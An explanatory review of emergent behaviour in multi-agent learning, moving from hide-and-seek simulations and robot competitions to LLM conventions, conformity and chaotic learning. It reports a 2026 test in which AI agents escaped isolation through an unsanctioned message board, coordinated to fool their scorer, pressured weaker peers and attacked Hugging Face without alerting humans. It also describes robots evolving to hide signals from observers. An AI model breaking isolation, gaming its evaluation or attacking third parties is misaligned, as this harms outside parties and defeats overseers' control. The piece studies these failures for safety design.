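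The main results come from three training runs. Baker and colleagues describe the sequence of stages as fairly robust as long as they randomised the arena, and they obtained all six stages again when each agent had a separate network. This suggests that surfing, though surprising, was not a fluke. But three runs are too few to reveal a strategy that appears in one run out of fifty. *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) does not settle how reliable the results are, because it let the agents fly and trained the two teams with different algorithms.

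Baker and colleagues also warn that scores are a poor guide to what agents have learned. When one team's gain is the other's loss, a flat score can mean that both teams are improving equally or that neither is improving. The hiders' score kept falling even after they learned to stop the seekers from surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. The researchers therefore measured how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These measures changed when strategies changed, but someone has to choose them beforehand. Measuring box movement also does not distinguish a seeker riding a box from a hider carrying one.

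The experiment is weaker evidence that agents will keep finding new strategies indefinitely. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the possible strategies in this arena are limited and that the agents would probably not get beyond the six stages. Some researchers were unimpressed for other reasons. Wojciech Jaśkowski, who develops automation systems, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in the experiment, since self-play had already produced new strategies in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

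### Flawed simulators and co-adaptation

These surprises have two separate causes. The simulator allows things the real world does not, and the learners co-adapt, with each one continually changing the problems the others face.

A single agent can exploit a flaw. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes one that exploited a flawed reward in a video game. The post explains that people often cannot state exactly what they want from an agent, so they reward something easier to measure. In hide-and-seek, the ramp launch needs only one seeker, a fault in the physics, and a reason to get over a wall. If engineers correct the physics, seekers can no longer launch themselves, however many agents are learning.

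Co-adaptation explains much of the rest. Forts, ramp use and ramp defence are all physically possible, and locking ramps away only became worthwhile once the seekers had learned to use them. Surfing depended on both co-adaptation and the simulator's movement rule. The rule had been there from the start, but seekers had little reason to ride boxes while they could simply push a ramp to the fort.

In another game, Baker and colleagues saw behaviour they call "completely surprising", though it exploited no apparent flaw in the physics. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, who again could not move at first. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box as soon as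 they finished.

A perfect simulator would not have prevented the hiders from learning to trap the seekers. The strategy required both a reward based only on the food and opponents that could not get out of the way. It isn't clear that it required two learning teams, because hiders might also learn to trap seekers that followed a fixed policy. In a building, the equivalent would be robots that shut another company's robots in a storeroom because those robots kept taking the lift.

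In most robot fleets, unlike in hide-and-seek, one operator owns all the robots and can reward them for the fleet's total output, so no robot gains by defeating another. This removes the arms race, but robots that learn together still change one another's circumstances, and fleets with different owners may compete for lifts, chargers or space on the road.

### Rules that would have excluded surfing

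If a safety engineer had written the rules for the arena before training began, "No agent may ride on a moving box" would have excluded surfing. Someone could write such a rule without having thought of surfing. A warehouse manager, for example, might ban riding on loads because people fall off them.

Other rules are more general. "An agent can push itself only while it is touching the floor" would correct the physics. To write it, a designer would have to notice that the movement rule was unrealistic, but would not have to work out what agents could do with it. "No agent may leave the floor" is cruder and would also prevent ramp use and the ramp launch. To think of it, a designer would only have to realise that a robot might fall on someone. The seekers would lose a legitimate tactic, but many fleets would lose almost nothing useful, since a delivery robot, for example, does not need to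 climb on furniture.

A rule can also protect a place instead of restricting a movement. "No seeker may enter a closed fort" covers ramps, surfing, launching and any method nobody has thought of. But the hiders didn't build forts until they had played 25 million episodes, so an engineer could hardly have written that rule in advance. Designers of real fleets can write such rules in advance more easily, because the people, stairs and fire exits that need protection are there before the robots arrive.

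How a rule is applied also affects what agents learn. In the food game, Baker and colleagues at first penalised hiders for going near the walls after the preparation phase. When they removed the penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers in half the time. When they applied it throughout the game, learning took twice as long, and the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. The hiders trapped the seekers in every version, finding another method when the penalty discouraged one.

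The rule about locks worked differently, because the simulator did not let seekers unlock a ramp that hiders had locked, and no amount of training could change that. Seekers still got into the forts. A lock only fixes a ramp in place, but the hiders were safe only if seekers could not use the ramp to gain height. The seekers brought a box to the locked ramp and used the ramp to gain height anyway. A rule that nobody can break may still fail if it restricts the wrong thing.

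A designer could therefore have written a good rule without foreseeing surfing, but would have needed to know which harm to prevent and how to enforce the rule without relying on the agents' rewards. This is much easier for "no robot may hit a person at more than a certain speed" than for "no robot may spoil another's work", because robots could spoil each other's work in countless ways.

### Competitive self-play on physical robots

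Researchers have since moved competitive self-play from simulation to physical machines. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to hide-and-seek. Its robot cars carry hollow blocks and folding ramps. Two teams each try to build a two-storey structure, but there is one block too few, so only one team can finish. Whenever a team wins often enough, the researchers freeze its policy and train only the other team until it catches up.

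The cars learned to drive into the other team's area and raise a block to stop an opponent from finishing. Zhao and colleagues saw this in two simulators and on the physical robots. A car also learned to take a block from the other team's structure and use it in its own. The cars received a reward for building, but none specifically for blocking or stealing.

Zhao and colleagues limited what each car could do. A car chooses from eleven actions, such as moving forward or lifting a block, and a filter replaces impossible or dangerous choices with "stop". Blocking passed the filter because it consists of permitted actions. The filter checks one car's action at a time, and lifting a block is a problem only when another car needs to get past.

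The policies also performed worse outside their training simulator. In that simulator, all the cars finish each action at the same moment, whereas real cars take longer over some actions than others. One of the two teams completed its structure in 73% of games in the training simulator, but in 43% in a more realistic one. Zhao and colleagues raised the 43% to 67% by making actions fail at random during training and starting some training games from situations that had arisen in the realistic simulator.

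In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained small drones to race in pairs and then flew them indoors. The drones received most of their reward for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of their opponent. They received nothing for overtaking or blocking, but learned to do both. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its opponent to the outside, where it hit the frame. The reward values may help explain such risky flying. A drone earned 50 points for completing a lap in the lead, but lost only 2 points, plus any it would have scored later, for a crash that ended its race.

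Drones trained by competing also carried their performance over better from simulation to real flight. Their average speed differed between the two by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for drones trained alone with a reward for progress along the track, and they crashed less often in the real races. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that a learning opponent exposes a drone to more varied situations. Competitive training may therefore make a robot more reliable, even though it also produces unplanned tactics.

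Other teams have restricted the robots' movements much more tightly before self-play begins. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), including Yi Wu from the hide-and-seek team, first taught four-legged robots to walk, dribble and kick. Self-play then taught the robots only which skill to use and in which direction. After three rounds of training, an attacker was bouncing the ball off a wall into the goal, and the defender learned to move across and meet the rebound. Throughout training and on the real pitch, a handwritten rule predicted where each robot was heading and stopped it from walking into another. The rule applied whatever tactic the robots had learned, but it depended on accurate predictions.

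Such restrictions are nearly necessary for two-legged robots. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboStriker* that humanoid robots learning to box with free control of each joint lost their balance before they could learn any tactics. The researchers therefore limited the robots to movements based on about 30 minutes of motion data from professional boxers. In *X-Box*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reduced the choice to 17 commands, including six punches and four dodges, and reported no falls in their real bouts.

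An engineer can examine 17 commands one by one, but nobody could examine every possible movement of a humanoid's joints. The engineer then knows what each robot can do at any moment, but not what a pair of robots will do over a whole bout, because even ten commands in a row can form about two trillion sequences. Fixed movements can therefore rule out harms that a single movement causes, such as a punch above a certain force, but not harms that come from the order of the movements or from another robot's response.

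Physical tests also suggest that simulator flaws more often make real robots perform badly than find clever tricks. Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *KlaskTron*, built a table-top game in which two machines use magnets to move strikers and hit a ball. Policies trained with idealised motors failed at once on the real machine, because they gave commands that the motors could not carry out. Policies trained with a model of the real motors worked, but won only one game in ten against a casual human player, often missing the ball by about a centimetre. A trick like the seekers' box surfing would probably fail in a similar way on wheeled robots. But a heavy robot that climbs onto a box and spins its wheels is a hazard even if it never reaches the fort.

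An operator can stop an autocurriculum by freezing the robots' policies before release. Surfing took 380 million episodes to appear, and robots that no longer learn cannot discover new strategies through further practice. But they can still meet robots unlike any they trained with. Pasumarti and colleagues raced their best drone policy against one trained with a different reward. On the same track, the best policy won 66% of races in simulation but none of three in the real world, even though its opponent flew badly there and lost to every other policy. The best policy crashed in all three real races, twice when clearly ahead, because the other drone's erratic flying put it in situations it had not met in training.

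## Aggression, deception and coordination that nobody taught

The racing drones and the hide-and-seek agents were rewarded for beating an opponent, so it is not very surprising that they learned to obstruct their opponents. But agents can also learn to attack each other when their rewards aren't defined in terms of an opponent.

### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe a game called Gathering, in which two simulated agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth one point, and a new one appears in its place after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself while the other is gone.

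Each agent had its own small neural network and learned as if the other agent were part of the surroundings. After 40 million steps of training, Leibo and colleagues measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. The agents fired often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for a long time, but largely left each other alone when apples grew back quickly. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the rate of fire, it almost always raised it.

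Scarcity determines what an agent gains by removing its rival. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, a rival doesn't reduce its harvest. Even agents that gave great weight to future rewards did not learn to fire then. When apples were scarcer, giving more weight to the future made agents more aggressive, because aiming takes time before it yields extra apples.

Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to aggression being the harder skill to learn. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but an attack has to hit a moving target.

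In a second game, Wolfpack, a larger network had the opposite effect. Two "wolves" chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. Cooperating takes more skill than hunting alone, because a lone hunter can ignore its partner, and wolves with larger networks hunted alone less often. Some pairs met before hunting together, while in others the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner. More capable policies can therefore make a group more or less peaceful, depending on whether fighting or cooperating takes more skill.

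A conventional analysis of the incentives would have missed this, because it leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues played peaceful and aggressive policies against each other, tabulated the scores, and found similar results in both games. Each game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they are both selfish.

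The experiment had two agents on a simple grid. The researchers supplied the beam, so the agents only had to learn when attacking with it would increase their rewards. That makes the result much easier to foresee than box surfing. Someone who knew the rewards and saw that apples were scarce could have guessed it. If delivery robots earn separate rewards and share too few chargers, their designer should expect them to learn to block one another, and can add chargers or reward the fleet as a whole before deploying it.

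### Hiding the food

Competition can also change what robots reveal. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) used artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. They simulated tracked robots in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when on top of them. Each robot gained a point for every unit of time it spent at the food and lost a point for every unit at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that other robots could see from a distance.

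Each robot's policy was a network with 33 adjustable numbers, initially set at random. Each generation had 1,000 robots in groups of ten. Mitri and colleagues kept the 200 with the highest scores, mixed and slightly altered their numbers to make 1,000 new robots, and sorted these into groups at random. They continued for 500 generations and repeated the whole process 20 times.

In one version of the experiment, the robots had to flash blue light at random. As they became better at finding the food and staying there, more of the light came from around the food, and robots evolved to drive towards the light. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight of the ten could fit round the food and newcomers sometimes pushed them away.

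Mitri and colleagues then let the robots' use of light evolve too. They measured how well the light revealed the direction of the food on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The value reached about 0.12 in generation 16, which is roughly what it would be if the brightest of four directions led to the food half the time, instead of the quarter expected by chance. It then fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots consistently flashed less near the food than near the poison.

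The light never became completely uninformative. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. As the light revealed less, robots followed it less, so a robot that still flashed lost little and selection against flashing weakened. The robots therefore remained very varied, and about a third drove away from blue light.

Calling this deception is a stretch. The robots withheld a signal but did not send a false one, and a network of 33 numbers cannot represent what another robot believes. But an operator who had used the blue lights to find the feeding robots would have seen most of the lights go dark, although nobody had intended to hide anything. Engineers who monitor a fleet through signals that the robots control should therefore check whether the robots benefit from changing those signals.

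The robots in this experiment gained because selection rewarded individual scores and the groups were reshuffled every generation, so helping a neighbour brought no benefit. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) states more generally that a swarm performs its user's task better when each robot's interest is closer to the group's. With some learning methods, robots even reduce their own chances of survival to help those they share information with.

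### Conventions in groups of language models

Even robots that share a reward, and so have no reason to hide food from each other, have to agree on things such as which side of a corridor to pass on. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how such agreements form among language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text.

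The experiment used a naming game. Two agents, paired at random, each pick a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent receives a record of its last five encounters. Its instructions do not mention a group, and it gains nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

In groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters, three of the four models settled on a single letter by round 15, while the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed on one letter. With only two letters, an agent that had just matched its partner nearly always repeated its letter, and one that had just failed nearly always switched to its partner's. A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches, and more agents adopt it.

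Groups of agents running the model Llama 3.1 came to favour the letter M over Q, although the letters are equivalent and each should win equally often if the agents have no preference. In 10,000 first choices, agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. The figure was still close to even after one encounter, at 48.7%, but rose to 56.3% after two.

The bias comes from how the model reacts to particular histories. An agent that has played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, next picks M 85% of the time. If the letters are swapped, it picks Q only 45% of the time. A model with no preference between the letters would produce the same percentage in both cases. The group bias is therefore present in the individual policy, but testing agents with empty memories cannot reveal it. This also makes the experiment a weaker example of unbiased agents forming a biased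 group.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. With enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. The number required depended on the model and the letter. In a group of 48 agents running Llama 3, a single committed agent, about 2% of the group, was enough. With Llama 2, as much as 67% of the group had to be committed agents. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

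Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. Language models' training data probably includes text about such games, so the models may be reproducing it. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and described repeating a successful choice as advantageous. They also argue that the rules build in agreement, because the program drops an agent's other options after a match.

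Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models they questioned treated the game as having only one partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. Knowing the game also does not explain why M wins out over Q, or why committed agents can overturn a convention. The reply is convincing about the bias and the tipping, but less convincing about agreement itself, since agreement is hardly surprising among models that tend to copy their last success. The dispute matters less to a safety engineer than to a social scientist, because a fleet that has picked up a harmful habit from its training data is as dangerous as one that has invented it.

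Group size also matters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run with the models themselves. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one they lacked, and sometimes reversed the one they had. One model preferred one word when tested alone, but groups of six or more settled on the other.

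Larger groups were more predictable. In one case the favoured word won 63% of the time in a small group, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with five agents could therefore mislead a designer about how fifty would behave, but the designer could predict this correctly by simulating fifty agents from the recorded probabilities. This works because the agents' memories are short enough to list every possible history.

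The agents in the naming game met one partner at a time. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) instead told each agent what all the others thought and asked it to choose between two opinions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. For nearly all of them, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion follows one formula:

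P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, h is the agent's own leaning, and β is how strongly it tends to conform. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

A large group settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, this equation has a second stable solution in which most agents hold the opinion they would otherwise reject. The leaning has to be smaller than

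√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. An agent with a leaning of 0.2 chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly split. Yet if a large group of such agents starts out firmly on the other side, it stays there, with about 94% holding the opinion they lean against. With a leaning of 0.3, an agent chooses its preferred opinion 77% of the time, and the group frees itself.

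For Gemma 3, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups on the wrong side, the formula correctly separated those that stayed there from those that recovered. On one contested question, they added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the stubborn agents left. On the question of renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

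The number of manipulators needed, 35 among 50, is not small, although De Marzo and colleagues call it that. They also use "misaligned" for any group that holds an opinion contrary to its usual leaning, whether or not that opinion is harmful. The finding about memory is more useful to a fleet operator. If a few faulty robots have led the others to behave badly, removing the faulty ones may not stop the behaviour, and inspecting the software of the remaining robots would show nothing wrong.

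### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of AI agents each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

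In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

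These agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject such answers. They soon shared the aim of fooling the scorer. Any general method would help all of them, whereas in Gathering only one agent can collect each apple. The attack on Hugging Face began largely as a search for information about the scorer.

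The agents developed roles within a day. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent joined with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the organiser.

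Some agents sought out others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would help the rest but would probably ruin their own tasks. When one agent tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run, another told it that its score was already spoiled and that the result would save hundreds. The first agent appears to have given in. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents took over as coordinators and divided the work into "lanes".

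The agents also developed rules for shared resources, with commands such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, only one agent in a team was allowed to change a file. When it stopped responding, a teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, received no objection and stepped in. The absent agent thanked it on returning. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent invited vetoes of a risky plan but went ahead after about 40 seconds.

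More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in, though many had written that it was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical. One explained that it was continuing because "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part and another that avoided deleting or restarting machines but otherwise carried on. Another agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to data. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

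This looks like the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured, but the agents on the board were not a random sample. Most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so they were already inclined to break the rules. They also had reasons to join other than conformity. In an AI classification of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 did so to get information about the scorer, 25 because they had an assignment or were following a division of labour, and 21 to help other agents.

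Training may have rewarded the agents for cooperating, though the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with others in certain cases, and OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

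Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents behaved as a tribe, not a swarm. Birds in a flock react to their neighbours, but these agents had shared norms, made sacrifices for the group and built institutions. Morris is right that this was not a swarm in the robotics sense, since any agent could read the whole board and a few directed many others. But the transcripts do not establish Morris's further claim that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community. Language models are trained on a lot of text about how human teams organise themselves, so Barrie and Törnberg's objection applies here too.

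The incident is weak evidence that nobody can write the right safety rules in advance. OpenAI had required the agents to be isolated from each other. That rule would have prevented the board, the roles and the joint attack, even if nobody had imagined them, but the isolation failed. Wijk and colleagues also think the impossible tasks contributed, and testers can look for those beforehand.

### Large teams that did the assigned work

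Large groups of agents do not always go wrong. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic, almost as many as used the message board. The team's task was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a computer can check every step. A smaller team had produced the first complete proof of this kind in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). That proof took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model did the job in 30 hours.

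The 1,000 agents worked under several layers of safety controls and shared their results through a database that their designers had provided. Their task was possible, and a proof checker accepts only valid steps, so they had less to gain by guessing how someone would score them. Any of these differences, or the difference in models, might explain why this team did its work and the agents on the message board did not. We cannot tell from this comparison which one mattered, but it does show that a thousand agents can share information and stay on their task.

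Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, and in such experiments Anthropic found collusion, sabotage and failures of coordination. This is a reason to give each robot in a fleet a defined role. But a hierarchy can still be unsafe, because the organiser and recruiters on the message board made the group better at cheating.

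### From software agents to robots

The results on apples and food apply fairly directly to robots, because they depend on scarcity and separate rewards rather than on anything specific to software. The robot cars that learned to take blocks from the other team's structure had much the same incentive as the agents in Gathering.

The language-model results are harder to apply to robots, because the naming game, the opinion experiments and the message board did not involve physical machines. A language model can, however, direct a team of robots by dividing up the work and exchanging messages, while conventional software controls their movement. Such teams may become more common, since Anthropic says its November 2026 models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations in testing before release.

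Software agents can copy a discovery with almost no effort. On the message board, one agent's successful method spread within hours to hundreds of others, who could use it at once. Robots on a shared network could pass on a plan just as quickly, but they would have to travel to carry it out. At 0.25 metres per second, the cloakroom robots' speed limit near guests, a robot takes almost seven minutes to cover 100 metres. Robots also have to recharge, and staff can see them gathering. An operator would have more time to notice and intervene, unless the robots were already next to the people they could harm.

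Conventions carry over more easily, because they need only repeated encounters. Suppose a hospital's robots have settled on passing each other on the right, and another company brings in a few robots that always pass on the left. A single newcomer might make all the hospital's robots switch if they learn from recent encounters as the Llama 3 agents did, but the newcomers might have to outnumber them if they learn as the Llama 2 agents did. A designer can prevent the switch by fixing the side in the software, but has to think of doing so for every convention that matters.

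Fleets are also smaller than OpenAI's test, so rare behaviour is less likely to appear on any given day. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unsanctioned message board on a given day, a test with tens of thousands of agents would probably produce one on the first day, while a fleet of 50 robots would take 200 days on average. A month-long trial of that fleet would have only about a 14% chance of revealing the problem.

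## Why joint learning is hard to predict

Designers choose the robots' rewards and training method, but it is still hard to predict what a fleet will learn before training it. Mathematicians have proved that certain methods settle on a good policy for a single robot in an unchanging building, but most of these proofs no longer apply when several robots learn at once. The group may have several stable ways to behave, or it may never settle.

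### The moving target

Suppose two robots often meet at a junction, and a robot that drives in gets through if the other waits. At first, the second robot waits 90% of the time, so driving in works for the first robot 90% of the time. Then the second robot learns to wait only 40% of the time, and the first robot's success rate falls to 40%, although neither the junction nor the first robot has changed. If half of the first robot's records date from before the change, averaging them all gives a success rate of 65%.

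In general, the chance that robot i's action leads from one situation to another is an average over what the other robots might do:

P<sub>i</sub>(s′ | s, a<sub>i</sub>) = Σ π<sub>−i</sub>(a<sub>−i</sub> | s) × P(s′ | s, a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>−i</sub>)

Here s is the current situation, s′ the next one and a<sub>i</sub> the robot's own action. The sum runs over every combination a<sub>−i</sub> of the other robots' actions, and π<sub>−i</sub> is the probability that their policies produce that combination. The P on the right describes the building and the machines and stays fixed, but π<sub>−i</sub> changes whenever another robot learns, so P<sub>i</sub> changes too.

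Proofs about single learners assume that P<sub>i</sub> is constant. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, explains that joint training breaks this assumption, so robots that learn as if they were alone may never settle. Researchers call this the moving-target problem. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), it gets worse the less the agents know about one another's policies.

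A single learner also has its own score as a natural measure of progress. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a group generally has no single quantity that all its members are improving, because a better policy for one robot can lower another's reward.

A shared reward gives the whole fleet one quantity to improve, which makes some proofs possible. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) lists results showing that robots with a shared reward can learn to reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies at which no robot can gain by changing only its own. However, these proofs assume that each policy is a table with a separate entry for every situation, which excludes the neural networks that most learning robots use. In practice, robots that learn as if the other robots' policies were fixed often learn well, but nobody can guarantee this beforehand.

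### Several stable outcomes

A group can also have more than one Nash equilibrium. Suppose robots A and B meet head-on in a corridor, and each keeps to its own left or right. They pass if they make the same choice and block each other if they don't. The table gives A's reward first, then B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

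"Both keep left" and "both keep right" are equally good, and neither robot can gain by leaving either one alone. Let x be the probability that A keeps left and y the probability that B does. Keeping left earns A an average of y, and keeping right earns it 1 − y. In a standard model of learning, the probability of an action grows at a rate equal to its current value times the action's advantage over the robot's average reward. For the corridor this gives

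dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Both robots learn to keep left if x and y add up to more than 1 at the start, and to keep right if they add up to less than 1. Robots that start at 0.45 and 0.60 end up on the left, although A at first slightly preferred the right, while robots that start at 0.45 and 0.50 end up on the right. Engineers usually set a network's starting numbers at random, so two training runs with the same rewards and software can produce opposite conventions.

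Either convention works within one fleet, but robots from separately trained fleets may block each other when they meet. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example, in which robots learn at random to swerve left or right and then crash half the time with robots from another training run. If every fleet has settled firmly on one side, the 50% crash rate is an average over pairs of fleets. Any two fleets either always pass or always block each other, so a successful trial with one company's robots can't be used to predict whether a trial with the next company's will succeed.

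Engineers can try to train robots that do not depend on arbitrary conventions. One method, from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), in effect relabels the interchangeable options at random during training, so that an agent cannot rely on its partner picking the same one. Treutlein and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two agents receive a reward only if they both pull the same one of ten levers. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, so their average reward is 0.11. With Other-Play, both agents choose the tenth lever and receive 0.9. In a corridor, the equivalent of the tenth lever might be a rule to slow down and wait, which takes a little longer but works with any partner.

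In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether Other-Play still works when the partners' software differs in detail, as it would between two manufacturers. They trained 176 policies with 22 versions of the code for a cooperative game called Yokai, and discarded half of the versions because their agents played poorly even with their own training partners. Agents from the remaining versions scored 4.89 on average with partners from other runs of the same version, and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one game and one training method.

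Treutlein and colleagues also showed that Other-Play can leave several equally good but incompatible policies, so the designers still need to agree beforehand how to choose between them. For a corridor, such an agreement is a traffic rule. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that human-like passing conventions emerge when robots learn to avoid one another, and developed a way to induce the desired ones. *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) rejects learned navigation on the grounds that it is hard to guarantee and does not make a whole fleet follow the same conventions.

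### Chaotic learning

In the corridor, learning at least settles. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) applied the same learning rule to rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. In their version, a tie scores ε for the first player and −ε for the second. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

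The players never reach the equilibrium unless they start there. If ε is zero, their probabilities circle it in a regular pattern. If ε is 0.25, some paths are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially, even though the rule isn't random. Learning is chaotic if the first player starts with 50% rock, 3% paper and 47% scissors, but regular if it starts with 50%, 4% and 46%. On the most chaotic path that Sato and colleagues tabulated for this ε, a small difference grows tenfold about every 47 units of time, so measuring the starting probabilities ten times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 47 units.

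Chaos does not make everything unpredictable. Every path earns each player the same average reward as the Nash equilibrium, although individual rounds vary more.

Rock-paper-scissors might be an unusual game. To find out how common chaos is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games with 50 moves and random rewards. Each player keeps a score Q<sub>i</sub> for every move i and updates it after each round:

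Q<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = (1 − α) Q<sub>i</sub>(t) + the average reward for move i against the opponent's current policy.

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e<sup>βQ<sub>i</sub></sup>. α (alpha) sets how fast old rewards fade, so a player with α = 0 never forgets and one with α = 1 remembers only the latest round. β (beta) sets how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. Γ (gamma) describes how the players' rewards are related in the game. It is −1 if one player's gain is always the other's loss, 0 if their rewards are unrelated, and positive if they tend to gain together.

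Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to larger groups and found these broad regions:

| | Players forget quickly (large α/β) | Players have long memories (small α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interests (Γ above 0) | One stable outcome | Several stable outcomes |
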